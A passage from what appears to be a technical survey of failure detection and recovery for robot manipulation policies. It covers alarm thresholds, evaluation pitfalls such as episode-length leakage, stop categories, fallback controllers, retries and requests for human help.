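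Under the cost rule, the operator should still respond, because a 15% chance of failure is well above the 4.8% break-even point. If the fallback works only a quarter of the time, the break-even point rises to 16.7% and responding to the same alarms is no longer worthwhile. A better policy may therefore need a higher threshold. Its remaining failures may also be of a different kind, so the detection rate measured on the old policy may not hold for the new one.

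Test sets often contain far more failures than a useful robot would produce. Half of the real-robot rollouts in *SAFE*, for example, were failures. Detection and false-alarm rates can carry over from such a set to a policy that fails less often, if its successes and failures resemble those in the set. The share of alarms that are real can't carry over, because it depends on how often the policy fails. The same is true of measures built on that share, such as F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve.

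### Earlier alarms or surer ones

Lowering a threshold generally makes alarms come sooner as well as more often. *SAFE* plots this tradeoff as a curve, with average detection time on the horizontal axis and balanced accuracy on the vertical axis. Each point is one threshold setting, so a good monitor has a curve near the top left. On unseen simulated tasks, SAFE's two probes had the best curves for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for π0 in SimplerEnv. They were about as good as the best alternatives in the other two tests.

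A vertical line on each plot marks the average time at which annotators judged that the failure happened. These times depend partly on convention. When a robot froze, the annotators marked the failure a few seconds after it got stuck, so an alarm at the moment of freezing counts as early. When a robot kept missing a grasp, they waited for a few more tries before marking the failure. If a rollout looked fine but ran out of time, they marked the failure at the end.

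Ma and colleagues use a similar plot but want the alarm close to the onset of failure or slightly before it. This target is better if the robot should stop only when something has gone wrong. In *SAFE*, an alarm at the first step gets the best possible detection time, even if the rollout then goes well for a minute. At the most accurate setting of Ma and colleagues' probe, the average alarm came before the average onset. Comparing averages can hide late alarms, because a few very early ones can offset them.

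Seligmann and colleagues combine accuracy and earliness in one number without marking failure onsets, which they consider arbitrary when a policy may retry a step. For each threshold, they calculate the precision (the share of alarms that are real) and the average detection time. Missed failures get a detection time of 1, as in *SAFE*, because the time limit reveals them anyway.

In the table of nine invented rollouts at the start, a threshold of 0.60 gives a precision of 75% and a penalised detection time of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, which raises precision to 100%, but the monitor then misses the tilted nut, which raises the time to at least 0.78. Plotting both values for every threshold, and leaving out any threshold that another beats on both, gives a curve. The combined measure is the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better.

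Two of their tests with X-VLA show what this adds. LIBERO-Plus is a simulated test set that varies the conditions of the LIBERO tasks.

| Test | Score | Area under precision–recall curve (higher is better) | Combined measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups, real robot | STAC | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Cups, real robot | Chunk consistency | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Objects, LIBERO-Plus | STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 |
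| Objects, LIBERO-Plus | Action-chunk entropy | 0.89 | 0.12 |

In the cup test, chunk consistency is clearly the better choice because it is nearly as accurate and detects failures much earlier. In the second test, entropy detects failures earlier but is less accurate. The combined measure can't settle which is better for a particular robot because it doesn't account for the consequences of false alarms and missed failures, or for how quickly the chance of a successful fallback declines.

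Suppose one monitor detects 70% of failures, early enough for the fallback to avert 90% of those. Another detects 95%, but so late that the fallback averts only half of them. The first prevents 63% of failures and the second about 48%. If their false-alarm rates are equal, the first monitor is better, even though it detects fewer failures.

### Joining two monitors

When either of two monitors can stop the robot, the alarm comes as soon as the first one fires. When both must agree, it comes no sooner than when the second one fires. Letting either monitor stop the robot therefore suits a pair in which one is quick and the other is thorough.

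VLA-FAIL combines two signals, chunk consistency and the distance between activations, and raises an alarm when either one indicates a failure. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, chunk consistency alone had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.96 and a combined measure of 0.27. Activation distance alone was less accurate but earlier, with 0.87 and 0.20. Together they reached 0.94 and 0.18, which is nearly as accurate as chunk consistency and slightly earlier than activation distance.

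The two rules differ in what an operator can promise about false alarms. With "either", the combined false-alarm rate is never more than the sum of the two separate rates, however the errors overlap. Two monitors set to 2.5% each will together stay within 5%. (Each then needs at least 39 successful rollouts for its conformal threshold, instead of 19.)

If an alarm requires both monitors to flag a rollout, the reduction in false alarms depends on how often their errors coincide. Two monitors that each flag 22% of successful rollouts would both flag only about 5% of them if their errors were independent. If a new tablecloth causes both to flag the same successful rollouts, the false alarm rate stays at 22%. Two scores computed from the same camera images are likely to share many such errors. A finger-width rule and a VLM probably share fewer, since one uses a position sensor and the other uses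 images.

The operator can run the combined monitor on successful rollouts and count its false alarms instead of guessing how much the two monitors' false alarms overlap. Running it on failed rollouts would show whether the two monitors miss the same failures, which may happen even if they seem complementary.

### Waiting for several alarming steps

A single monitor can also produce fewer false alarms if it raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row. With 50 independent checks per rollout and a 1% chance of a high score at each, 39% of successful rollouts contain at least one high score, but only about 1 in 20,000 contains three in a row.

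In practice, however, high scores come in clusters. If every harmless disturbance lasts five checks, requiring three high scores in a row before raising an alarm removes no false alarms. Recordings of successful rollouts show how long such disturbances usually last. In the VLA-Scope tests, many successful rollouts crossed the threshold only temporarily, so requiring several high scores in a row might have helped.

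Requiring three high scores in a row before raising an alarm delays the alarm by 0.8 seconds if the monitor checks every 0.4 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second covers 40 cm. The rule also misses a failure that raises the score only briefly, as a dropped cable that rolls out of view might.

Smoothing a monitor's score also delays its response. If the raw consistency score of Seligmann and colleagues jumps from zero to a steady high level, the smoothed score takes seven predictions to get halfway there. Their activation distance needs no smoothing, which is one reason it responds sooner.

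### How episode length gives away the answer

In many simulated tests, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs until the time limit. The length of a rollout then indicates its outcome, so a monitor can seem accurate without detecting anything.

When failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, the difference in length can raise a monitor's AUROC. This most obviously affects running totals such as STAC's, but it also affects the highest score in a rollout. Suppose a monitor produces a random number at each step, successes last 13 steps and failures last 28. In a pair of one success and one failure, the highest of all 41 numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the failure with probability 28/41. The monitor therefore has an AUROC of 0.68, even though it has no information about the robot.

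Those lengths are the medians from a failure-detection test in an appendix to *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about how VLAs respond to reworded instructions. The test ran OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts actions in chunks of eight, on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks in which the instruction identifies one of two black bowls by its location. The number of chunks the policy had predicted separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

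Li and colleagues then tested four detectors. Three measure how much the planned actions change when the team rewords the instruction, slightly alters the images or adds noise to the policy's activations. The fourth compares successive action chunks. They scored each detector on whole rollouts and on only the first five predictions, which every rollout reaches. The last column comes from a second set of 500 rollouts with an extra mug in the scene.

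| Detector | AUROC, whole rollouts | First five predictions | First five predictions, extra mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Noise in the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Successive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

The drop in the second column doesn't prove that the detectors are useless, because the original set had only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, which Li and colleagues say is too few to show whether the signals work. Many failures also haven't begun after five predictions, so a cut-off that short tests only whether the detectors can warn very early.

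Their fairer comparison looks at rollouts after the same elapsed time. At the 12th prediction, for example, it includes only the rollouts still running and tests whether the scores so far are higher in those that will eventually fail. Differences in rollout length therefore can't inflate the result. Medical researchers use the same idea when they compare only patients who are still alive at a given date.

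With the extra mug, where 51 rollouts failed, rewording gave an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62 from the first prediction to the seventh, while the other three signals were at chance. The others rose above chance from about the eighth prediction, and by about the 12th, activation noise and chunk comparison had overtaken rewording, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. These signals do predict failure, but less accurately and later than an AUROC of 1.000 suggests. Even the early signal from rewording is of little practical use by itself, because catching 80% of failures from the first five predictions would mean flagging 67.5% of successes.

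Li and colleagues point out that the later comparisons contain mostly slow successes, and that they tested only one policy under one kind of change. The rewording method also takes about three times as long because it needs four predictions instead of one.

Elapsed time is still a legitimate signal for a working robot. Only 85 to 175 rollouts remained in the later comparisons, and these should include all 51 failures, because failed rollouts run to the time limit. A rollout that was still running therefore had between a 29% and 60% chance of failing, up from 10% at the start. A simple timer can use this signal, so a more complicated monitor should be credited only for what it adds to the timer.

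### Which results have this problem

Li and colleagues did not audit published detectors, so their result is a reason to check each one but doesn't support a conclusion about the field as a whole.

*SAFE* controls for rollout length in its main comparison. For each LIBERO-10 task, it cuts every rollout to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. In SimplerEnv and on the Franka arm, every rollout of a task ran for the same time whether or not the robot had succeeded. SAFE's lead in AUROC therefore isn't an effect of length. The cut may be too strict, because it hides any failure that begins after the shortest rollout has ended. The paper describes the cut only for the AUROCs, not for the curves of accuracy against detection time. On LIBERO-10, a monitor could still score better on those curves by detecting that a rollout has gone on too long.

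Ma and colleagues use the same ten tasks and don't describe cutting the rollouts. Their figures suggest that length didn't dominate the results, though. SAFE's MLP score is a running total, so uncut rollouts should have pushed its AUROC towards 1.000, but it reached only 0.677 in their test with π0 on unseen tasks. Their step-by-step measure could have a milder form of the problem, because the latest steps exist only in slow or failing rollouts, and a monitor that tracked only elapsed time would classify many of those steps correctly.

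The scores of Seligmann and colleagues are not running totals, which greatly reduces the effect of rollout length, but a longer rollout still gives a score more chances to peak. STAC's results in their simulated tests are somewhat suspect. With X-VLA, its precision–recall area was 0.99 or 1.00 on all four task sets even though its alarms were late, a pattern that length could produce. With π0.5, the area was only 0.40 to 0.50 on the same sets, so length can't be the whole explanation.

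The same mistake affects the sorting of training data. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, scored 80 simulated demonstrations of placing a bowl on a plate. In 64 of them, the gripper opened too early and the arm kept moving empty until the 500-step limit, while the successful ones ended after about 325 steps. Bedi then cut all 80 to 324 steps. In 91% of the failed demonstrations, the gripper had already opened by then.

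| Score | AUROC, full length | AUROC, 324 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Isolation forest (finds unusual actions) | 1.000 | 0.440 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 0.712 |
| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.957 | 0.804 |

Gripper timing looked like the weakest of these four scores before the cut but was the strongest afterward, probably because it measures the actual mistake. This is only one task with one artificial fault, but it shows that length can change the ranking of methods as well as inflate their results.

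### Ten detections out of ten

A perfect result in a small test doesn't show that a monitor catches nearly every failure. If it catches ten failures out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 69% to 100%. The lower limit is 69% because a monitor with that detection rate would catch all ten failures 2.5% of the time.

The table shows the lower end of that interval when a monitor catches every failure in a test, and the number of attempts needed to collect the failures.

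| Failures, all caught | Lower end of the interval | Attempts if 10% fail | Attempts if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 83% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 93% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 96% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The same uncertainty applies to false-alarm rates. In the chair-pushing test, Sentinel raised one false alarm in ten successful runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. Under the cost table's assumptions, a monitor with a rate in that range could be very good, or it could be worse than having no monitor if the policy is reliable.

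Researchers can compare two monitors more efficiently by running both on the same rollouts, because only the rollouts on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose one monitor catches 45 of 50 failures and the other catches 40. If they disagree on five failures and the first is right each time, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If they disagree on 15 and the first is right on ten, the figure is about 30%. The detection rates are the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how often the monitors disagreed.

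Many rollouts of a few tasks can also make a test look larger than it is. If a monitor has to work on new tasks, the number of tasks tested matters more than the number of rollouts per task. In the SimplerEnv tests in *SAFE*, with one unseen task per robot and 100 rollouts per task, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across three random choices of task. The rollouts measured performance on each task quite well, but they were a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

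### Recordings and working robots

Most of the results so far come from recordings. The policy runs to the end, and the team either computes the scores and alarms afterwards or ignores the alarms during the run. In *SAFE*, for example, nobody intervened during a rollout.

Because nothing stops the robot, the researchers see how every rollout ends and can tell false alarms from real ones. They can also test ten monitors on the same recordings without running the robot again.

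But a recording can't show whether an alarm would have helped. It gives no estimate of *r*, the chance that the fallback works, so it leaves out half of the cost rule. It can also hide the monitor's delay. Seligmann and colleagues ran the slow sampling-based monitors on replays, where the monitors could take as long as they needed without affecting the robot.

Alarms that affect how the robot is controlled also change the data the monitor receives. Li and colleagues tested a controller that queries the policy more often when different wordings of the instruction lead to different plans. They set a threshold for this disagreement score that 10% of predictions in normal rollouts should exceed. In recordings where the score had no influence, 15.6% of predictions exceeded it, compared with 33.3% when the score controlled how often the policy predicted.

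The increase appeared within every task, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain it. High scores made the controller check more often, so it collected more readings in the situations that produce high scores. If a robot spends 10% of its time in such situations and predicts eight times as often there, those situations account for 47% of its predictions. A robot that retries after an alarm could have a similar problem, because second attempts start from positions that may be rare in the calibration recordings.

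A live test can measure the benefit of the fallback directly. The operator runs the monitor in every rollout but, in a randomly chosen half, only records the alarms and doesn't let them trigger the fallback. Suppose each half has 40 rollouts with an alarm, and 30 of the 40 fail without the fallback while 12 of the 40 fail with it. The fallback has then reduced failures after an alarm by a net 60%. The rollouts without the fallback also continue to show which alarms are false.

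Bedi's results show why the final outcome should be measured separately. Bedi used each score to select 60 of the 80 demonstrations, then trained a new policy on each selection. Gripper timing had the best AUROC, but the policy trained on its selection succeeded in only 13.3% of attempts. A score that compared the overall motion with good demonstrations had an AUROC of 0.638, and its policy succeeded in 90.0%. Choosing training data differs from stopping a robot, but in both cases the score that ranks examples best may not lead to the best result.

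To show reliably in live tests that a monitor raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, an operator needs about 200 attempts with the monitor and 200 without it. Guardian's retries raised successes from 34 of 60 attempts to 44 of 60. This is promising, but if the monitor made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

Repeating the same starting positions with and without the monitor reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. When Li and colleagues ran one policy twice from the same 500 simulated starting states, with no change in the set-up, 4% of the rollouts ended differently because of small numerical differences in the computation.

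## What the robot does after an alarm

After an alarm, the robot can stop, switch to another controller, try again or ask a person for help. The response must take effect while the failure can still be prevented.

### The time budget

Between the first sign of trouble and a standstill, the robot has to take an image, compute the failure score, decide what to do and brake. These steps have to fit into the time before the failure becomes irreversible:

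*t*(sense) + *t*(score) + *t*(decide) + *t*(brake) < *t*(irreversible)

Suppose an arm carries a box across a table at 0.5 m/s, and someone puts a glass 30 cm in front of the box. At that speed, the box reaches the glass in 0.6 seconds. If the arm slows down at 2.5 m/s², it needs 0.2 seconds and 5 cm to stop. The table compares a monitor that takes 50 ms per check with a VLM that takes 2 seconds.

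| Step | 50 ms monitor | 2 s VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check, at worst | 0.05 s | 2.00 s |
| Compute the score | 0.05 s | 2.00 s |
| Decide | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Brake | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.31 s | 4.21 s |
| Distance the box would travel | 10.5 cm | 206 cm |

The wait is included because the glass may appear just after a check has begun. With the fast monitor, the box stops almost 20 cm short of the glass. Requiring three high scores in a row would add only 0.1 seconds and 5 cm of travel. With the VLM, the box hits the glass long before the alarm. To stop in time, the arm could move at no more than 7.5 cm/s with the VLM, compared with 98 cm/s with the fast monitor.

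Monitors can be fast or slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) ran a fast embedding check 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. They report that this was 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies that each query took about 18 seconds.

The deadline for responding depends on the failure. A glass that slips from a gripper 80 cm above the floor lands 0.4 seconds later, and stopping the arm does not save it. The failure becomes irreversible at the slip, so only a monitor that predicts the slip can help. ContactGuard, which checks a grasp half a second before the gripper closes, leaves enough time for a 0.2-second stop. A badly folded towel has no deadline, so a slow VLM is good enough to detect it.

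### Three ways to stop

The IEC 60204-1 standard defines three categories of stop for machines. The table follows the definitions in *Stop Categories* by Universal Robots, which makes robot arms.

| Category | How the robot stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | On |

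A robot has less control over where it ends up in a category 0 stop, even though this kind of stop sounds the safest. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that after the power goes off, inertia keeps the joints turning until friction in the brakes holds them. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt.

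In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along its path as it slows down. The section *Protective stop and emergency stop* in the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller describes a version in which the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about one second.

A category 2 stop is usually the most sensible response to an alarm from a learned monitor, because the robot keeps its posture and can continue from the same place if the alarm was false. Being able to continue matters when a monitor interrupts 5% or more of successful rollouts. Universal Robots reserves category 0 stops for cases such as an exceeded safety limit or a fault in the safety system.

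### Why the safety-rated stop stays separate

A safety-rated stop has to meet a reliability target that learned monitors fall far short of. Doosan Robotics lists the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHd) for its safety functions, along with a performance level, a grade defined in the standard ISO 13849-1. Universal Robots reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified all its safety functions to performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

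Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake every ten hours and a learned monitor misses 10% of these mistakes. The robot then makes one undetected dangerous mistake every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate that level d allows. The comparison is rough, because the PFHd covers faults in the safety equipment, not situations that a detector fails to recognise.

Testing alone can't close that gap, because an operator would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets the level d rate. That is more than 340 years on one robot, and the count would have to restart after each change to the monitor or policy.

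Engineers can let the learned monitor add stops but never remove any. The certified functions then limit force and speed whatever the monitor's score. If the monitor fails, the robot loses an extra check, but a person who touches the arm has the same protection as before. If a low failure score could switch off the force limit, that person's safety would depend on a neural network. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum also argue, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, that keeping safety separate from control makes the system simpler.

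The certified stop can't replace the learned monitor either. It responds when the arm pushes too hard or moves too fast, but not when the arm gently sets the nut down beside the peg.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a robot isn't always safe. If an arm freezes while pouring from a cup, the cup stays tilted and the liquid keeps flowing. If it freezes while pressing a jammed nut onto a peg, it may keep pushing on the nut. A category 0 or 1 stop cuts power, so it could also make the robot drop whatever it was carrying if the gripper needs power to hold on.

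In these cases, the robot should move briefly before stopping, either to turn the cup upright or to back away from the peg until the force drops. Unlike a plain stop, this fallback must account for what the robot was doing.

A humanoid robot is the hardest to stop safely because it has to keep its balance. Cutting the power makes its legs give way. Locking its joints in the middle of a step can also make it fall, because its weight may not be above its foot. For a rigid body that pivots on one edge, with its weight concentrated 1 m above the ground, a lean of 1° grows to 20° in about 1.2 seconds. The balance controller therefore has to keep working after the alarm until the robot has finished the step and reached a stable posture, such as a crouch, in which it can safely switch off.

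*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes the same problem for a delivery drone whose vision fails. The drone can land as a fallback, but landing at once may put it in the middle of a busy road.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a system that switches between two controllers. One performs well but is too complex to trust fully. The other is simpler and performs less well, but engineers can show that it is safe. The aim is to combine the abilities of the complex controller with the safety of the simple one.

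For example, a program can sort a list with a fast, complicated method, then check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, the program falls back on a slow, simple method, so the final list is always sorted correctly.

A robot can't undo a movement after checking it, so it has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the simple controller only brakes. If the arm is a distance *d* from a wall and can brake at a rate *a*, the learned policy may keep control as long as

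*d* ≥ *v*Δ*t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here Δ*t* is the time until the next check, and *v* is the highest speed the arm could reach by then. If checks run every 50 ms and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s² from a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the switch has to happen at least 7.5 cm from the wall. If the arm could reach 1 m/s, that distance would be 25 cm.

This rule checks only whether the robot could still brake in time, not whether the policy is about to fail, so it needs no failure score. If the measured distance and the braking rate are right, the robot won't hit the wall, however bad the policy is. However, the robot also brakes when the policy was about to turn away by itself.

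The approach is harder to apply to the other failures in manipulation. An engineer can calculate the braking distance to a wall more easily than the set of positions from which a tilted nut will still slide down the peg. There may also be no simple controller that can fold a towel, in which case the switch protects people and equipment but doesn't finish the task.

### Keeping a safe plan available

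The braking rule works because the robot can always brake. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone consider robots whose fallback isn't always available, such as a drone that has to cross a road before it can land. Their method uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.

At every step, their controller makes two plans. The normal plan uses the position that a neural network estimates from camera images. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain correct when the network fails, such as speed. The plans have to meet three conditions:

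*R*ₖ ⊆ *X* for *k* = 0, …, *T*,  *R*(*T* + 1) ⊆ *X*(safe),  *u*(normal) = *u*(fallback) at the first step

*R*ₖ is the set of all states the robot could be in after *k* steps of the fallback plan, allowing for wind and measurement errors. The first condition requires all of these states to be in *X*, the set of permitted states. The second requires the plan to end in *X*(safe), a set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, for example by standing on the ground away from the road.

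The third condition requires both plans to start with the same action. If the vision fails after that action, the robot is already one step into a fallback plan that works, so it can continue with that plan. The guarantee holds only if the monitor raises the alarm by the time the position error becomes too large.

In simulation, a drone with this controller slowed down before the road and did not cross until it had a fallback plan that reached the other side. Another drone, which looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, landed on the road.

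The team then tested the monitor and fallback together on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. In one demonstration without a fallback, it began to rain after 20 seconds, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. With the monitor, the aircraft braked to a stop when an autoencoder's reconstruction error became too high.

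Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it. They used conformal prediction to limit missed vision failures rather than false alarms, so they needed calibration runs in which the vision failed. The bound is

P(missed failure) ≤ δ + 1 / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of those runs and δ is a risk level that the operator chooses. To reach a total of 5%, *n* has to be at least 20. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time.

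With the total risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. This is strong evidence that the combination can prevent harm, though only under the kinds of weather used for calibration. The other stops were unnecessary because the monitor detects bad position estimates, and an aircraft can sometimes stay on the runway despite one. The method doesn't let the aircraft return to normal control after an alarm.

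A robot arm would need its own set of safe states, such as holding the glass still and upright over the table. The planner would then avoid moving the glass past the table's edge unless the arm could bring it back. Calculating every state that the arm and glass could reach is much harder than calculating where an aircraft will roll to a stop, particularly when objects touch or slip.

The 2024 system of Sinha and colleagues keeps several fallbacks available while its slow language model chooses among them. At 20 control steps a second, an 18-second answer would require keeping them available for about 360 steps. A hovering drone or an arm holding a cup upright could do that. This frees the slow model from the time budget that the fast check still has to meet.

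### Trying again

Stopping safely doesn't get the nut onto the peg. The simplest way to finish the task is to repeat the step that failed. If a policy succeeds with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, one retry after every failure raises the success rate to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*

If attempts were independent, one retry would raise a policy's success rate from 80% to 96%. But they rarely are, because the cause of the first failure is often still there. Suppose the policy always fails in 10% of scenes, perhaps because a cup has an unfamiliar shape, and succeeds in eight of nine attempts in the rest. Its success rate is still 80%, but a retry raises it to only 89%, and a third attempt would add about one more percentage point.

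A retry also needs a suitable starting position. If the nut has rolled behind the peg, the policy's training data may contain no demonstration that starts with the nut there.

### Learning to get back to a familiar state

Vats and colleagues test a task in which four engineered controllers pick up a small loaf of bread from one bin and put it in another. When the bread lies close to a wall, the gripper hits the wall and would hit it again if the robot retried.

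RecoveryChaining learns a recovery policy that brings the robot to a state from which its engineered controllers work. After an alarm, the policy can make small movements, such as 2 cm to the left, or hand control back to any of the controllers. In training, once the policy hands control back, the simulator runs the remaining controllers to the end. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it learns by trial and error where each controller works.

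It found two ways to pick up the bread. It either turned the gripper so that it no longer hit the wall, or pushed the bread away from the wall first.

The table also includes a comparison method that used successful runs to learn where the controllers work, then trained a recovery policy to reach those places. The last column, calculated from the first and third columns of results, gives the net share of failures that RecoveryChaining removed.

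| Simulated task | Controllers alone | Comparison method | RecoveryChaining | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread between bins | 70% | 76% | 90% | 67% |
| Box on shelf | 51% | 56% | 83% | 65% |
| Box on cluttered shelf | 38% | 43% | 57% | 31% |

RecoveryChaining did better partly because it could use the controllers in ways their designers hadn't intended. On the shelf, it sometimes moved the box deeper than usual before starting the placing controller, which then straightened the tilted box by pushing it against the back of the shelf. No successful run contained this movement, so nothing steered the comparison method toward it.

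The method did not recover when the box had turned far in the gripper, because the policy had no measurement of the box's angle. A sensor that detects slipping might help.

On a real arm, the team caused collisions by giving the robot the wrong position for the shelf. The robot had trained only with a box, but it recovered in all five trials with the box, all five with a mustard bottle and four of five with a can. This is promising, but with 14 recoveries in 15 trials, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%.

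Applying this method to a VLA would take a lot of computation, because each time the recovery policy handed back control in training, the simulator would have to run the VLA to the end of the task. Vats and colleagues also note that the method can't work if the original controllers are unreliable everywhere, because there is then no good state to return to. That could be a problem for the many VLAs that succeed in fewer than half of their attempts at unfamiliar tasks.

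### Corrections from a vision-language model

If a VLM suggests a correction in words, such as "move left", it doesn't specify how far the arm should go. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a VLM to output the correction as a movement the robot can execute directly, given as seven numbers specifying changes to the gripper's position, angle and opening.

The team created the training data in a simulator. Their software takes a successful motion and shifts or turns the gripper at one stage, or makes the arm freeze. If the task then fails, the software picks a position on the failed path and another on the successful path, and calculates the movement from the first to the second. It replays the task with this correction and keeps the example only if the task now succeeds. This produced about 131,000 corrections for picking up, pushing and stacking cubes, and the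 team added 56,000 examples without failures.

The VLM takes control every ten steps. If it detects a failure, it makes a correction and returns control to the policy. The table shows results for 75 simulated runs per policy, with success counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Policy | Successes alone | Successes with the VLM | Failures removed | Added time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
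| π0-FAST | 59 | 62 | 19% | 3.9 s |
| OpenVLA | 11 | 28 | 27% | 9.1 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68 | 74 | 86% | 3.8 s |

The improvement for OpenVLA is too large to be chance. OpenVLA-OFT would show a difference as large as the one observed about 6% of the time if the VLM had no effect and the runs were independent. The three extra successes for π0-FAST are very weak evidence that the VLM helps.

The VLM also raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success from 53% to 71% on two objects the policy had not trained on, a sphere and a charger. With a different robot arm, stacking success rose from 56% to 76%, and the other two tasks were already at 100%.

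It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the direction of the corrections. In the example that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, OpenVLA's arm was almost frozen until the VLM moved it. A random push might sometimes be enough to get a stalled arm moving, and a comparison with random pushes would show how often.

A separate test suggests that the directions do contain useful information. Lin and colleagues measured the cosine between the VLM's corrections and the correct ones. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Their VLM averaged 0.65, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about zero.

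Their VLM also distinguished failures from successes with 91% accuracy, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. A model that always answered "no failure" scored 24%, so about 76% of the test examples were failures, and always answering "failure" would have scored higher than GPT-4o.

All these tests took place in simulation, and Lin and colleagues attribute most of the added time to the simulator's replanning. A simulation can pause until the VLM finishes, but a real cube may keep sliding in the meantime. The method also corrects only motions, so it wouldn't help a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

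Another option is to train the policy on recoveries so that it needs less help when it runs. Qi and colleagues do this with an agent that writes both failure detectors and recovery programs. They accept a recovery program only if it works in at least 70% of held-out cases. They run it both from the moment the failure appears and from an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided it. A monitor is still necessary for failures that the agent hasn't seen.

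### Asking a person

A person can often fix failures that the robot has no program for, but only if someone is available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits the robot's requests for help. The person temporarily takes over the robot's controls, and the policy can later train on what the person did.

The robot asks for help when either of two scores is too high. The first is novelty, measured by how much the actions vary between several copies of the policy trained on different samples of the data. The second is the risk of failure, 1 − *Q*, where *Q* estimates the probability that the policy will reach the goal from the current state, with later success counting for less. When a ring is jammed against the side of a peg, the situation may look familiar from training but still have a high risk of failure.

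The operator sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps. The threshold for novelty is then the value that 1% of earlier states exceeded, and the threshold for risk is set the same way, so the total can approach 2%. In one test, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

The robot takes back control only when its planned action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for earlier states. This risk limit is much stricter than the one for requesting help. If the two limits were the same, control could switch back and forth every few steps when the risk is near the threshold.

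Hoque and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot that threads a ring over a cylinder, a task very like placing a nut on a peg. The table compares it with other ways of deciding when a person should take over. Each method trained its own policy on the help it received, so the policies differ in how well they work alone. The last two columns are averages over successful attempts with help.

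| Method | Successes alone | Successes with help | Takeovers | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger (predicted gap between robot's and person's actions) | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger (same, with longer takeovers) | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger (person watches and decides) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
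| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 | 9.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |

ThriftyDAgger matched the success rate of a person who watched the whole time, but it needed a person to perform about a fifth of all actions. In a second test, a real surgical robot routed a cable around pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help from a person, who performed only about 2% of the actions.

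Interruptions have a cost of their own. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*)

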